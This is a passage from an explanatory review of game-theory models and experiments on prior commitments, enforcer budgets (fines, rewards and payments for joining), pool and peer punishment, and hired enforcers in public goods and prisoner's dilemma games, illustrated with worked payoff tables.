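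Since ε is positive, r + F must be more than n + 1. The harsher the dilemma, meaning the smaller r is, the more members proposers must require. For five players, the rule gives:

| Multiplier r | Fewest members who gain by going ahead | Fewest that proposers must require to beat defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

The middle column ignores the arrangement cost and is based only on whether members do better than they would with no project. Rational players might accept such an agreement even though outsiders gain more from it. Players who copy the most successful strategy will not sustain it, because in any mixed group that goes ahead, outsiders receive as much of the public good as members without contributing. Proposers must therefore refuse to go ahead with small groups, even when they would earn more by going ahead.

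The condition for beating acceptors is ε < c(r − 1)/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). It doesn't depend on F, since acceptors always accept. For five players with r = 3 and c = 1, ε must be below about 0.88.

Simulations that included all the strategies matched these conditions. With r = 4 and ε = 0.25, proposers who required three, four or five members could spread among plain defectors, while those who required one or two could not. Proposers of one kind or another dominated the population about two thirds of the time. The most successful proposers required more members when r was lower or when agreements were more expensive to arrange. The compensation hardly affected how many members they required.

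Han and colleagues then considered agreements that last several rounds. If some members cheat, proposers can claim compensation and end the agreement, or carry on as long as enough members contribute. With r = 3 and ε = 0.25, the most successful proposers required four members at the start. They could tolerate more cheating in agreements that lasted fewer than about ten rounds, but had to insist on four contributors throughout in those that lasted more than about forty.

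The laboratory evidence supports strict participation requirements, since Cherry and McEvoy's deposit agreements worked best when everyone had to join. But as Han and colleagues point out, that experiment set the arrangement cost to zero, so it could not test the effect of this cost, the most important parameter in their models. McEvoy and colleagues did make agreements costly, but every member paid the same amount, so nobody could accept an agreement and leave the proposer to pay for it.

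### Agreements to do different things

Sometimes people do best by acting differently from one another, and then they must also agree on who gets the better role. Ogbo, Elgarig and Han (2020) extend the model to such problems in *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments*. Two firms each choose between a technology with a benefit of 6 and one with a benefit of 2, and adopting either costs 1. If they choose differently, one earns 5 and the other earns 1. If they choose the same technology, competition leaves each with a fraction α of the technology's benefit.

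With α = 0.5, two firms that both adopt the better technology earn 2 each, or 4 together. If only one adopted it, they would earn 6 together, but the adopter would get 5 and the other firm 1, and neither wants to be the firm that earns 1. An agreement can solve this if the firm with the better technology pays the other. With an arrangement cost of 0.1, a payment of 1.95 leaves each firm with 2.95.

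The firm that accepts the worse technology has no reason to break this agreement. If it switched to the better one, it would earn 2 instead of 2.95, even before paying compensation. The firm that owes the 1.95 does have a reason, because it could take its profit and then refuse to pay. The model includes no firm that does this, so it still relies on outside enforcement of the payment, though it hardly needs anyone to punish the wrong choice of technology.

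Agreements are useful here only if competition is severe, meaning that α is low. Ogbo and colleagues find that proposers succeed when α is below about 0.66 if arranging an agreement costs 0.1, and below about 0.58 if it costs 1. When α = 0.7, two firms that both adopt the better technology earn 6.4 together, more than the 6 they would earn by adopting different technologies. In that case agreements can make the population poorer.

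A later paper, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), models a third party, rather than one of the firms, arranging the agreement. Firms that join share the cost, so none can join at another's expense.

In a group of firms, the best outcome may require a certain number to adopt the better technology and the rest to adopt the other. Ogbo and colleagues find that agreements help most in such cases. If the market has room for every firm to use the better technology, there is nothing to coordinate, and firms that pay to arrange agreements lose out to those that don't.

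## How an enforcer should spend its budget: fines, rewards for keeping the agreement, or rewards for joining

The third party in the 2025 technology model collects the arrangement cost from everyone who joins, and it also has money to spend. Han had already asked how such an enforcer should spend its money in the prisoner's dilemma. It can fine members who break the agreement, reward members who keep it, or pay people to join.

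### Eight strategies

Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate. The agreement forms only if both players join, and each then pays half of the arrangement cost ε. A strategy also states what the player does if the agreement forms and what they do if it doesn't, so three decisions with two options each give eight strategies. Four of them explain most of the results:

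- Compliers join, cooperate if the agreement forms and defect if it doesn't.
- Trusting compliers join and cooperate in either case.
- Cheats join and defect in either case.
- Refusers never join and always defect.

In the running game, the player named on the left earns these amounts before any fines or rewards:

| | Complier | Cheat | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complier** | 1 − ε/2 | −1 − ε/2 | 0 |
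| **Cheat** | 2 − ε/2 | −ε/2 | 0 |
| **Refuser** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The enforcer has u to spend per player. Suppose first that it spends nothing on getting people to join. Then, whenever an agreement forms, a cheat loses u if the enforcer uses fines, and a complier gains u if it uses rewards.

Compliers and cheats bear the same arrangement cost, ε/2, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. Without incentives, a cheat earns 1 more than a complier, whether its partner complies or cheats. Compliers are therefore risk-dominant over cheats if u > 1, whether the enforcer uses fines or rewards. For other payoffs, the condition is u > (T + P − R − S)/2.

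Refusers are a different problem. With fines, compliers are risk-dominant over them if

(R − ε/2) + P > P + P, which gives ε < 2(R − P).

With rewards, a complier earns u more in every agreement, and the condition becomes

ε < 2(u + R − P).

With a budget of 2 in the running game, fines work for arrangement costs up to 2, and rewards work for costs up to 6. People who refuse to join are never fined, so a larger fine does not make joining more attractive.

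Giving compliers a reward of u has the same effect as paying u to everyone in the agreement and then fining the cheats u. The payment to everyone offsets part of what members pay to join. With a budget of 2, rewards at an arrangement cost of 6 therefore produce exactly the same behaviour as fines at an arrangement cost of 2.

Han's simulations match these limits. Rewards produced more cooperation than fines in most cases, and their advantage grew with the budget and the arrangement cost. Fines did better only when the budget and the arrangement cost were both small, for example with a budget of 0.5 and an arrangement cost below about 0.5.

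However, the two schemes can spend different amounts from the same budget. If everyone complies, an enforcer that uses fines keeps its money, while one that uses rewards pays out u per player every time. Han acknowledges that rewards may cost more when compliance is common.

### Why sharing the cost triples the limit

The limit of 2 for fines is three times the limit of 2/3 when the proposer alone paid for the agreement. The 2/3 limit came from acceptors, against whom a proposer paid 1.5ε in total (ε/2 with another proposer and ε with an acceptor). In Han's model, a complier pays 0.5ε in total (ε/2 with another complier and nothing with a refuser). These payments secure the same advantage, b − c, in both models, so members can bear three times the cost.

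In Han's model, the enforcer charges both members of an agreement before it spends anything on fines or rewards, so nobody can benefit from an agreement without paying for it.

### Paying people to join

Many real programmes pay people to take part. Han mentions schemes to help pregnant women stop smoking and the lotteries that several countries, including the United States, used to encourage vaccination against Covid-19.

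In the model, the enforcer spends a share α of its budget in this way. Everyone who is willing to join receives αu, even if their partner refuses and no agreement forms. The remaining (1 − α)u pays for fines or for rewards for compliance. The payoffs then give these limits in the running game:

- Cheats do worse than compliers if (1 − α)u > 1.
- With fines, refusers do worse than compliers if ε < 2(1 + 2αu).
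- With rewards for compliance, refusers do worse than compliers if ε < 2(1 + u + αu).

A payment for joining helps compliers more when it is combined with fines than with rewards for keeping the agreement. With fines, compliers gain αu both when they meet each other and when they meet refusers. With rewards, the payment for joining replaces money they would have received for keeping the agreement, so they gain only when they meet refusers.

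With a budget of 2, the limits are:

| Share spent on joining | Left to deter cheats | Highest ε with fines | Highest ε with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | cheats do better | cheats do better |

The enforcer should spend a larger share of its budget on rewards for joining when joining costs more, and Han's simulations show the same pattern. If the share is too large, cheats take over, because they collect the reward for joining and the enforcer has too little left to make cheating unprofitable. An enforcer with a budget of 2 can therefore spend at most half of it on rewards for joining.

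A budget of 1 barely deters cheating, even if the enforcer spends all of it on deterrence. Han still found that paying people to join increased cooperation when the cost of arranging the agreement was high, but not when it was 0.5.

These limits show which strategy has the advantage in a pair, but not how often people cooperate. For 100 players with β = 0.1 and a budget of 2, Han's formulas give roughly these shares of time spent cooperating:

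| How the enforcer spends its budget | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines only | 61% | under 1% |
| Fines, with a quarter of the budget for joining | 85% | 31% |
| Rewards for compliance only | 90% | 73% |
| Rewards for compliance, with a quarter for joining | 95% | 85% |

Rewards for joining help most when combined with fines, as Han also found. At ε = 4, spending a quarter of the budget on joining and the rest on fines is just enough to make compliers and refusers evenly matched. The population still cooperates less than half the time because trusting compliers give refusers another way to take over.

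### How mistakes can help

As long as agreements always form, compliers and trusting compliers earn the same, so trusting compliers can replace compliers by chance. A refuser who meets a trusting complier can exploit it, earning 2 and leaving it with −1. With fines only and ε = 1, about three quarters of the takeovers by refusers begin with this replacement.

Rewards provide some protection against refusers. With u = 2 and ε = 1, two trusting compliers who meet earn 2.5 each, more than a refuser gets by exploiting one of them. A few refusers then can't easily spread, which is partly why rewards perform so much better than fines at that cost.

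Han also let players mistakenly refuse when they mean to join, or join when they mean to refuse, with probability χ. If χ is 5%, two players who both mean to join fail to form an agreement 9.75% of the time. Without an agreement, compliers defect and trusting compliers cooperate, so a complier earns 1 more than a trusting complier would, whatever the partner does. This gives compliers an average advantage of about 0.1 and lowers the chance that a single trusting complier takes over a population of 100 from 1% to about 0.6%.

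The mistakes also make compliance evolutionarily stable if the budget is large enough. Without them, none of the eight strategies is strictly stable, because each earns the same as another strategy. But overall cooperation increased only slightly in Han's simulations, because every mistake also prevents an agreement. The best share of the budget to spend on rewards for joining was smaller when mistakes were more common. Mistakes in the game itself, such as defecting by accident, had little effect.

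### Is the cooperation worth having?

Han measured how often people cooperate, but how much they gain from cooperating depends on the payoffs. Before fines and rewards, two compliers earn 1 − ε/2 each, where ε is the arrangement cost, and two defectors earn 0. If ε is above 2, the compliers would have been better off without the agreement.

Fines alone stop working once an agreement costs more than it is worth, but rewards can still sustain it. With a budget of 2 and an arrangement cost of 4, each complier pays 2 to join, gains 1 from cooperation and receives 2 from the enforcer. The complier ends up with 1 and so has a reason to join again, but the enforcer has paid out 2, so together they have lost 1.

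At ε = 4, the 73% cooperation reached with rewards therefore leaves the population about 0.7 per player worse off than if everyone had defected. Spending a quarter of the budget on rewards for joining raises cooperation to 85% and makes the loss larger. At ε = 1, a kept agreement is worth 0.5 to each member after the arrangement cost, so raising cooperation from 61% with fines to 90% with rewards makes the population better off. An enforcer should compare the arrangement cost with the value of cooperation before paying people to take part.

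This comparison leaves out benefits to people outside the agreement. If a pregnant woman stops smoking, her child benefits too, which could justify a programme that costs more than she gains. The comparison also assumes that the arrangement cost is spent on something that uses up resources, such as a court. If the enforcer returned the money to compliers, it would in effect be a refundable deposit, and only the running costs would be lost.

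Han assumes that rewards reach people in full. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, drop this assumption in a model without prior agreements. They define social welfare as everyone's total payoff minus what the enforcer spends. If the enforcer spends θ on a cooperator, who receives only aθ, each cooperator adds

b − c − (1 − a)θ

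to social welfare. In a large population, the reward must be at least c/a to make cooperating as profitable as defecting. The gain from cooperation then exceeds the waste only if a > c/b. In the running game, this means that more than half of the money has to reach the cooperators.

When an enforcer fines a defector, social welfare falls by both the amount the defector loses and the amount the enforcer pays to impose the fine. This waste stops once everyone cooperates, whereas an inefficient reward scheme keeps losing money for as long as it succeeds.

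Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best incentive for social welfare is either zero or close to a value given by a simple formula. It generally differs from the incentive that produces the most cooperation and from the one that costs the enforcer least. They total payoffs only while cooperators and defectors are both present, so a strong incentive can lower the total just by making the population settle sooner. This doesn't happen with the long-run shares in Han's model, and the best incentives in the two models aren't directly comparable.

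Han, Song and colleagues (2026) review many such mechanisms in *Cooperation versus social welfare* and argue that the main aim should be social welfare, not cooperation alone. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that two stable outcomes can have similar levels of cooperation but very different levels of welfare.

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026) tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 people. Punishment raised welfare by up to 43% in some versions and reduced it by up to 44% in others. A scheme that raises welfare in one setting may therefore lower it in another that looks similar.

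### When members can walk away

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) lets players leave the game even after they have joined an agreement. If either player leaves, both receive an exit payoff between 0 and 1. Each member pays the full arrangement cost ε instead of half. Players have three possible actions after the joining stage, which gives 18 strategies.

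Without incentives, the chance to leave made people slightly more willing to join over a wide range of costs. But as soon as joining cost anything, almost nobody cooperated. People left instead, more often when the exit payoff was higher.

Song and Han then compared a strict rule, which rewards only members who cooperate, with a flexible rule, which also rewards members who leave, because they have not cheated anyone. Under the strict rule, with an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one.

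The flexible rule produced less cooperation because some players joined, left and collected the reward. When the reward is small, leaving is attractive because it avoids the risk of cooperating with a cheat. The reward has to exceed 1 before cooperating is risk-dominant over cheating, whereas members who leave do better than cheats even without a reward.

Yet Song and Han found that the flexible rule gave higher welfare when the exit payoff was very high, and over a much wider range of exit payoffs when the budget was 0.5 or less. Suppose the exit payoff is 0.8 and joining costs 0.1. Two members who cooperate earn 0.9 each before rewards, two who leave earn 0.7, and two who cheat earn −0.1. If the budget is too small to make cooperation secure, members do better by leaving than by cheating each other.

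When the arrangement cost rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the strict rule was better in more cases. Members who join only to leave waste the arrangement cost, so raising it increases the loss from this loophole.

An exit payoff also makes an agreement harder to justify, because cooperation now has to be better than leaving, not just better than mutual defection. An agreement is worthwhile only if the arrangement cost ε is less than 1 minus the exit payoff, so the limit is 0.2 when the exit payoff is 0.8. Under the strict rule, a reward of u lets compliers do better than people who refuse and leave, even when ε exceeds this limit by up to u. As in Han's model, the enforcer can therefore end up paying for agreements that lose money overall. Song and Han found cases in which most players cooperated but high arrangement costs left the population with a net loss.

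### Agreements among neighbours

In groups larger than two, players who refuse to join an agreement may still benefit when others keep it. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) models this problem with 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player takes part in five public goods games, one centred on themselves and one on each of their four neighbours. Players copy neighbours who earn more. Joining is free, and the agreement takes effect if enough of the five players in a group join.

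Fines had no effect when the agreement needed only one member, because the refusers had no need to join and the enforcer could fine only members who defected. Fines worked best when they were large and four or five people had to join. This fits the deposit experiments, in which penalties for members were most effective when the agreement required everyone. However, a requirement of three or four allowed some cooperation to survive with smaller fines.

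Rewards produced similar levels of cooperation whatever the participation rule. They gave players a reason to join even where refusers could have benefited from other people's agreement. But rewards weren't always better than fines, which had a clear advantage when four of the five players had to join.

One reason is that the enforcer had a fixed budget for each group and divided it equally among the people it rewarded or fined. With a budget of 1, it could fine a single cheat 1 but reward five compliers only 0.2 each. In *First carrot, then stick* (2015), Chen, Sasaki and colleagues make the same point about limited budgets generally. Rewards and fines of equal size have the same effect on a player's choice, but rewarding many cooperators or fining many defectors is either very expensive or ineffective. It therefore makes sense to reward cooperators while they are rare and switch to fines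 once defectors are rare.

Cooperation could also survive on the grid in a way that it can't in Han's model. When all five players had to join and contributions were multiplied by only 1.1, small fines produced a cycle. Cheats replaced compliers because cheating was still profitable, and refusers then replaced cheats because refusers paid no fines. Compliers could then replace refusers by forming clusters and cooperating with one another. A larger fine could break the cycle by eliminating the cheats, leaving only compliers.

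### When the temptation to cheat is larger

The right share of the budget to spend on rewards for joining also depends on how much members gain by breaking the agreement. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* shows this with two competing firms, where the one with the better technology can break the agreement and keep the profit it promised to share.

The study compared two markets. In the first, the better technology earns a firm 5 if its rival chooses the worse one, which earns 1. In the second, the better technology earns 2 instead of 5. If both firms choose the better technology, each receives half of its benefit. The arrangement cost and the enforcer's budget were both 1.

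In the first market, paying firms to join helped little. When the enforcer rewarded firms for keeping the agreement, coordination fell steadily as the share of the budget spent on joining grew. When it used fines, coordination rose slightly up to a share of about 0.2, then fell. In the second market, coordination under rewards stayed high until the share exceeded 0.9, while fines worked best with a share of about 0.6.

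The payoffs explain the difference. In the first market, a firm that keeps the profit it promised to share gains 2. For compliers to be risk-dominant over such firms, the enforcer needs more than 1.5 for compliance, which exceeds its whole budget. Spending on rewards for joining only increases the shortfall. In the second market, a firm gains only 0.5 by breaking the agreement, and two firms that both break it compete with the same technology. These effects cancel out, so even a small incentive for compliance gives compliers the advantage, and the enforcer can spend most of its budget on rewards for joining.

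When the enforcer spent nothing on rewards for joining, rewards for keeping the agreement produced more coordination than fines at every budget the researchers tried. When it spent part of its budget on rewards for joining, the ranking sometimes changed. In the first market, fines were usually slightly better, by up to 7.5 percentage points. In the second, rewards for keeping the agreement were up to 31 points better, but fines were up to 11 points better for some budgets and ways of dividing them.

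### Do real people respond more to rewards?

*Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas* reports an experiment with fines and rewards too small to make cooperation the most profitable choice. In some cases, participants could also leave. Even small fines significantly increased cooperation, while rewards alone increased it only slightly. The researchers suggest that fines may have worked by drawing attention to misbehaviour.

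The players in that experiment had no agreement to join, so it doesn't directly test Han's result. In Han's model, rewards do better because they persuade people to join. Han noted in 2022 that laboratory comparisons of rewards and punishments had not included prior agreements. A suitable experiment would let people refuse an agreement and would vary the cost of joining. If the model is right, fines should do about as well as rewards when joining is nearly free, and worse than rewards as joining becomes more expensive.

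Such an experiment would also need to record how much the enforcer paid out. These models assume that the budget comes from outside the population. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) states this assumption openly and gives the United Nations and the European Union as examples of institutions with money to spend. An enforcer that has to raise its budget from the players can't treat rewards as free to them, and it has to raise more as more players comply.

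## Who pays the enforcer: standing funds, hired punishers and deposits compared

If no outside body funds the enforcer, the players have to raise the money themselves, and each would rather leave that to the others. Suppose five players each have 20 units and want to contribute 10, and each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every player. An enforcer who charges 20 units in total could make everyone contribute. If the players split the fee equally, each pays 4 and ends up with 26, compared with 20 without cooperation. But if the other four would cover the fee anyway, a player who pays nothing ends up with 30, while the four who pay end up with 25 each.

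Enforcement is therefore itself a public good, as Toshio Yamagishi argued in *The provision of a sanctioning system as a public good* (1986). Yamagishi let players pay into a fund that fined whoever had contributed least. Andreoni and Gee report in *Gun for hire* (2012) that contributions rose in that experiment, but players were better off only under some of the cost schemes.

Fining second-order free riders, the players who don't pay for enforcement, raises the same problem again, because somebody has to pay to impose those fines and players can leave that cost to others.

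### Why peer punishers disappear

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared peer punishment with a punishment fund among players who copy one another. Groups of five form at random from 100 players. Each member can contribute 1, which is tripled and split equally among the other four. Members earn 2 each if all contribute and 0 if none does. Anyone can also stay out and earn 1.

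A peer punisher contributes, then pays 0.7 to fine each defector in the group 0.7. A defector among four punishers receives 3 but pays 2.8 in fines, which leaves 0.2 instead of the 2 it would have earned by contributing.

Once everyone contributes, there is nobody to punish. A plain cooperator, who contributes but never punishes, then earns the same payoff of 2 as a punisher, so plain cooperators can replace punishers by chance. Nobody notices the change until defectors appear and too few punishers remain to deter them.

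If players always copy whoever earns more and rarely experiment, the population consists of peer punishers 94% of the time, according to the model's formulas. Fining cooperators who don't punish doesn't raise this figure, because nobody can identify them until there is a defector to punish. But when players choose a strategy at random in about 1% of their updates, cooperation collapses and most players stay out of the game.

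Peer punishment is expensive while people are still learning to cooperate. Andreoni and Gee cite seven studies in which it reduced earnings in the short run. Earnings rose in an experiment where groups stayed together for 50 rounds, but fell sharply in others where people could retaliate against their punishers.

### A fund that fines those who don't pay

In pool punishment, players pay before the game. Each fund payer in the model contributes 1 to the public good as usual and also puts 0.7 into a fund, and each such payment raises the fine on every defector in the group by 0.7. A player who joins four fund payers earns these amounts:

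| What the fifth player does | Fund fines only defectors | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Pays into the fund and contributes | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes only | 2 | −0.8 |
| Does neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 |

If the fund fines only defectors, it is cheaper to cooperate without paying into the fund. More people then do so, the fund runs out of money and defectors return. Fining those who don't pay into the fund makes paying the best choice. The fund can impose this fine even when everyone cooperates, because it has a record from the start of who has paid, which peer punishers lack.

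The long-run results for 100 players are:

| Punishment available | Are second-order free riders fined? | Time spent under punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | no | 14% |
| Fund | yes | practically always |
| Peer punishment | yes or no | 94% |
| Both | no | 95%, almost all of it under peer punishers |
| Both | yes | practically always under the fund |

The drawback is that members pay for the enforcer even when there is no one to punish. When everyone cooperates, fund payers earn 1.3 each and peer punishers would earn 2, so the fund uses up more than a third of the gain from cooperation. Sigmund and colleagues write that "Efficiency is traded for stability." In their model, the fund remains viable as long as its members earn more than the 1 they could get by staying out. It could therefore charge almost 1 and waste nearly half of the gain.

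Players can't easily return to the cheaper system, because one who leaves the fund to become a peer punisher saves 0.7 but pays a fine of 2.8. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave people both options, and most chose the fund when it also punished second-order free riders. The researchers describe the fund's members as "stably trapping each other".

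A fund might also deter defectors by being visible. Members pay before anyone has cheated, so potential defectors can see from a well-filled fund that cheating will be punished. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) argue in *Sanctions as honest signals* that this effect can be crucial. Without it, a fund in their model, as in that of Sigmund and colleagues, is stable only if it punishes non-payers and can arise only if people are free to stay out.

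### The freedom to stay out

If everyone has to play, a population of defectors will keep defecting as long as players only copy those who earn more. A lone punisher pays both to contribute and to punish, so it earns less than the defectors and nobody copies it. But if people can stay out and earn 1 elsewhere, defectors earning 0 copy them, and soon hardly anyone plays.

In such a population, a single fund payer finds no partners and also earns 1. Because everyone earns the same, this player is as likely to gain an imitator as to switch strategies. If there are two fund payers, they can play together and earn 1.3 each, so others start to copy them. Plain cooperators can begin in the same way, but defectors soon exploit them and the cycle starts again. Fund payers have another chance to spread in each cycle, and the fund lasts once it is established.

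The freedom to stay out also reduces the fine an institution needs. In *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki, 2013), everyone who plays pays an entrance fee to the institution, which rules out second-order free riding. The institution can impose fines totalling u times the number of players, and it divides this total among the defectors. In a group of five, a lone defector loses 5u, but five defectors lose only u each.

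Suppose contributing costs 1. If everyone has to play, a u above 0.2 is enough to keep a cooperative population cooperative, but getting a population of defectors to cooperate takes a u above 1. Between these values, the outcome depends on how many players cooperate at the start. With u = 0.5, cooperation spreads only if at least about 52% do. When people can stay out, any u above 0.2 eventually leads to full cooperation from any starting mix, as long as the gain from cooperation exceeds the entrance fee. Sasaki found that the freedom to stay out helped much less when the institution used rewards.

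These models assume that people who stay out don't affect those who play. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, drop this assumption. A patient who switches to private care makes public hospitals less crowded, for example, while an expert who leaves a group that shares knowledge takes expertise away from it. When staying out was worth 1, the effects on peer punishment were:

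| Each person who stays out | Multiplier needed for punishers to prevail | Time under punishers when the multiplier is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| adds 1 to the public good | about 1.4 | 88% |
| has no effect | 2 | 86% |
| takes 1 from it | about 3 | 13% |

Helpful outsiders can also destroy cooperation. When staying out was worth only 0.5 and each outsider added 1 to the public good, the population defected almost all the time. If three of five people stay out, for instance, two defectors share the 3 units the outsiders add and get 1.5 each. Since this is more than the 0.5 they would get by staying out, defectors have no reason to leave, and the cycle that lets punishers spread never starts.

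All these models assume that people who stay out give up the benefits of the public good. That is realistic for an irrigation system that can cut off non-members, but not for cleaner air. There, staying out is a form of free riding, so it can't be expected to rescue cooperation as it does in the models.

### Hiring a punisher

Andreoni and Gee let groups hire an enforcer one round at a time. Each of the four group members had five tokens per round. A member could keep a token for $3 or contribute it, which paid all four members $2 each. Members therefore earned $15 each if nobody contributed and $40 each if everyone contributed all their tokens.

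The enforcer, a computer program, followed these rules:

- It fined only the lowest contributor, and set the fine so that this member ended up $3 worse off than the second-lowest contributor.
- If several members tied for lowest, all of them paid.
- If all four contributed the same amount but less than five tokens, each paid $3.
- If everyone contributed all five, nobody paid.

Suppose the members contribute 0, 2, 4 and 5 tokens. Before the fine, the member who gave nothing has $37 and the member who gave 2 has $31. The enforcer fines the lowest contributor $9, leaving that member with $28. If that member had given 3 tokens instead, they would have ended up with $34, and the enforcer would have fined the member who gave 2. That second member would then do better to give more than 3. Nobody wants to be the lowest contributor, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute all five tokens.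 Anyone who then kept one back would gain $1 but pay a fine of $6.

The fine can be small because it only has to make last place worse than second-to-last. As members try to avoid last place, their contributions move closer together and the fine shrinks. Andreoni and Gee compare the enforcer to police who stop only the fastest car on the road.

An ordinary fine could be even smaller. A member gains only $1 by keeping a token, so a fine of slightly more than $1 per token kept would be enough to deter this. But to charge that fine, an enforcer would need to know exactly what each member had contributed, while the hired enforcer needs to know only what the two lowest contributors gave.

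Hiring an enforcer cost the group $2 per round, and each member had $1 to contribute. As in an assurance contract, members got their money back if they offered less than $2 in total, but any excess over $2 was not refunded. If the others each paid $0.50, a member who withheld payment prevented the hiring and lost $25 to save $0.50. But any two members could pay the full $2, so each still had some reason to wait for the others.

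The experiment involved 192 people, who played ten rounds of one game and then ten of another, with new groups every round. In peer punishment, a member could spend $1 to take $3 from another. The averages per person were:

| Game | Tokens contributed | Earnings after punishment | Cost of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 1.56 | $23.82 | – |
| **After ten rounds without punishment** | | | |
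| Enforcer imposed on the group | 4.57 | $37.28 | $1.06 |
| Enforcer for hire | 4.16 | $35.44 | $1.35 |
| Peer punishment | 4.11 | $30.69 | $5.86 |
| **After ten rounds of peer punishment** | | | |
| Peer punishment | 2.33 | $22.89 | $4.74 |
| Peer punishment and enforcer for hire | 3.67 | $31.87 | $2.45 |

Groups hired the enforcer in 85% of rounds when it was the only form of punishment, and in 72% when they could also punish one another. They usually paid more than the price. In rounds when groups without peer punishment failed to hire the enforcer, members contributed only 0.71 tokens on average and earned $19.55.

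After ten rounds without punishment, groups contributed about as much with peer punishment as with an enforcer for hire, but the groups with peer punishment earned less because they spent so much on punishing. Groups with an enforcer spent less because the enforcer imposed far fewer fines, even though each dollar of fines cost more. In the game with only an enforcer for hire, groups spent an average of $0.74 per dollar of fines, compared with $0.33 under peer punishment.

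The size of the advantage is uncertain. Having an enforcer for hire raised average earnings by 15% in one comparison and about 40% in the other. The two figures differ largely because peer punishment worked much worse in groups that had already used it for ten rounds, which Andreoni and Gee call surprising and do not explain. In the groups that had started without punishment, the advantage also shrank over the last five rounds as peer punishment improved.

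When people could also hire an enforcer, they largely stopped punishing one another. The average cost of peer punishment fell from $4.74 to $1.03. It was $0.63 in rounds with a hired enforcer and $2.08 in rounds without one. By round 19 it had fallen to zero in groups with an enforcer, where people could still punish one another but left it to the enforcer.

Forbidding peer punishment is riskier than making it unnecessary. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, an institution that fined peer punishers instead of defectors reduced cooperation almost to zero, below its level with no institution. The fines removed players who both cooperated and provided the only deterrent to defection. Fining only defectors produced the most cooperation.

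Andreoni and Gee's groups largely overcame the second-order problem, but the problem was mild because a group could gain up to $100 for $2. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran likewise found in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good* that people will keep contributing to a system of penalties when doing so is cheap relative to the benefit. Neither result shows that volunteers would support an enforcer who cost a third of the gain, as the fund does in Sigmund and colleagues' model. Andreoni and Gee's enforcer also never broke its own rules, which a human enforcer might do.

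### A deposit that covers punishment too

A hired enforcer costs money even when everyone cooperates. In *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment*, Sasaki, Okada and colleagues (2015) tried to avoid this cost by extending Gerber and Wichardt's refundable deposit. Players in their model pledge to cooperate and to punish those who don't, and they get the deposit back only if they do both.

The game has three stages:

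1. Players may give a deposit D to a neutral institution or pay a non-refundable fee into a punishment fund.
2. Each player meets a random partner and decides whether to cooperate, at a cost of 1, which gives the partner 3.
3. Each player meets another random person, knows what that person did in the first two stages and decides whether to punish.

Players are fined 3 for defecting and another 3 for not committing, which here means neither making a deposit nor paying into the fund. A punisher spends 1 to impose each fine. Someone who defects without committing can therefore lose 6, and punishing them costs 2.

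Each player's payoff depends on how common the strategies are. Let x be the combined share of committers and fund payers, q the share of peer punishers, y the share of players who defect and z the share who have not committed. Everyone receives the same average benefit from other people's cooperation, and the rest of the payoff is:

| Strategy | Behaviour | Rest of the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | doesn't commit, cooperate or punish | −3x − 3(x + q) |
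| Plain cooperator | only cooperates | −1 − 3x |
| Peer punisher | cooperates and punishes defectors | −1 − 3x − y |
| Fund payer | pays 2 into the fund, which does the punishing, and cooperates | −1 − 2 |
| Committer | makes a deposit, cooperates and punishes both offences | −1 − z − y |
| Fake committer | makes a deposit, defects and doesn't punish | −3(x + q) − D |

If everyone is a committer, there is no one to punish, and each earns 3 − 1 = 2. If everyone pays into the fund, each earns 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, the same as if everyone defected. This example strongly favors deposits because the fund uses up the whole gain from cooperation, and a cheaper fund would narrow the gap.

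Among committers, a fake committer saves the cost of cooperating but loses the deposit and also pays a fine. Faking therefore doesn't pay if

D > c − f₁,

where c is the cost of cooperating and f₁ is the fine for defecting. Without the fine, the deposit would have to exceed c, the same condition as for a single-round deposit in a two-player game. Here the fine of 3 already exceeds the cost of 1, so any deposit is enough to deter defection among committers.

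The deposit has to be larger to make people punish. A committer who meets a defector who has not committed can save 2 by doing nothing, so the deposit must exceed 2 for punishing to be worthwhile. A committer who neither cooperates nor punishes saves at most 3. *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment* gives the same figure as sufficient to keep fake committers out of any mix of committers and fund payers. In general, the condition is

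D > c + g₀ + g₁,

where g₀ and g₁ are the costs of punishing someone for not committing and for defecting.

The deposit can also deter committers from punishing cooperators if the rules forbid it, since a committer who breaks the rules loses the deposit. Players who have not committed can still punish cooperators, and only sufficiently large fines will stop them.

### Which groups can take over

Peer punishers, fund payers and committers can each keep defectors out once they are common enough. They differ in how common that is, and in what happens when plain cooperators appear. With the values above, each strategy spreads if its share of the population exceeds these levels:

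| Strategy | When everyone else defects | When everyone else is a plain cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punisher | 50% | never, because both earn the same |
| Fund payer | 50% | 67% |
| Committer | 37.5% | 25% |

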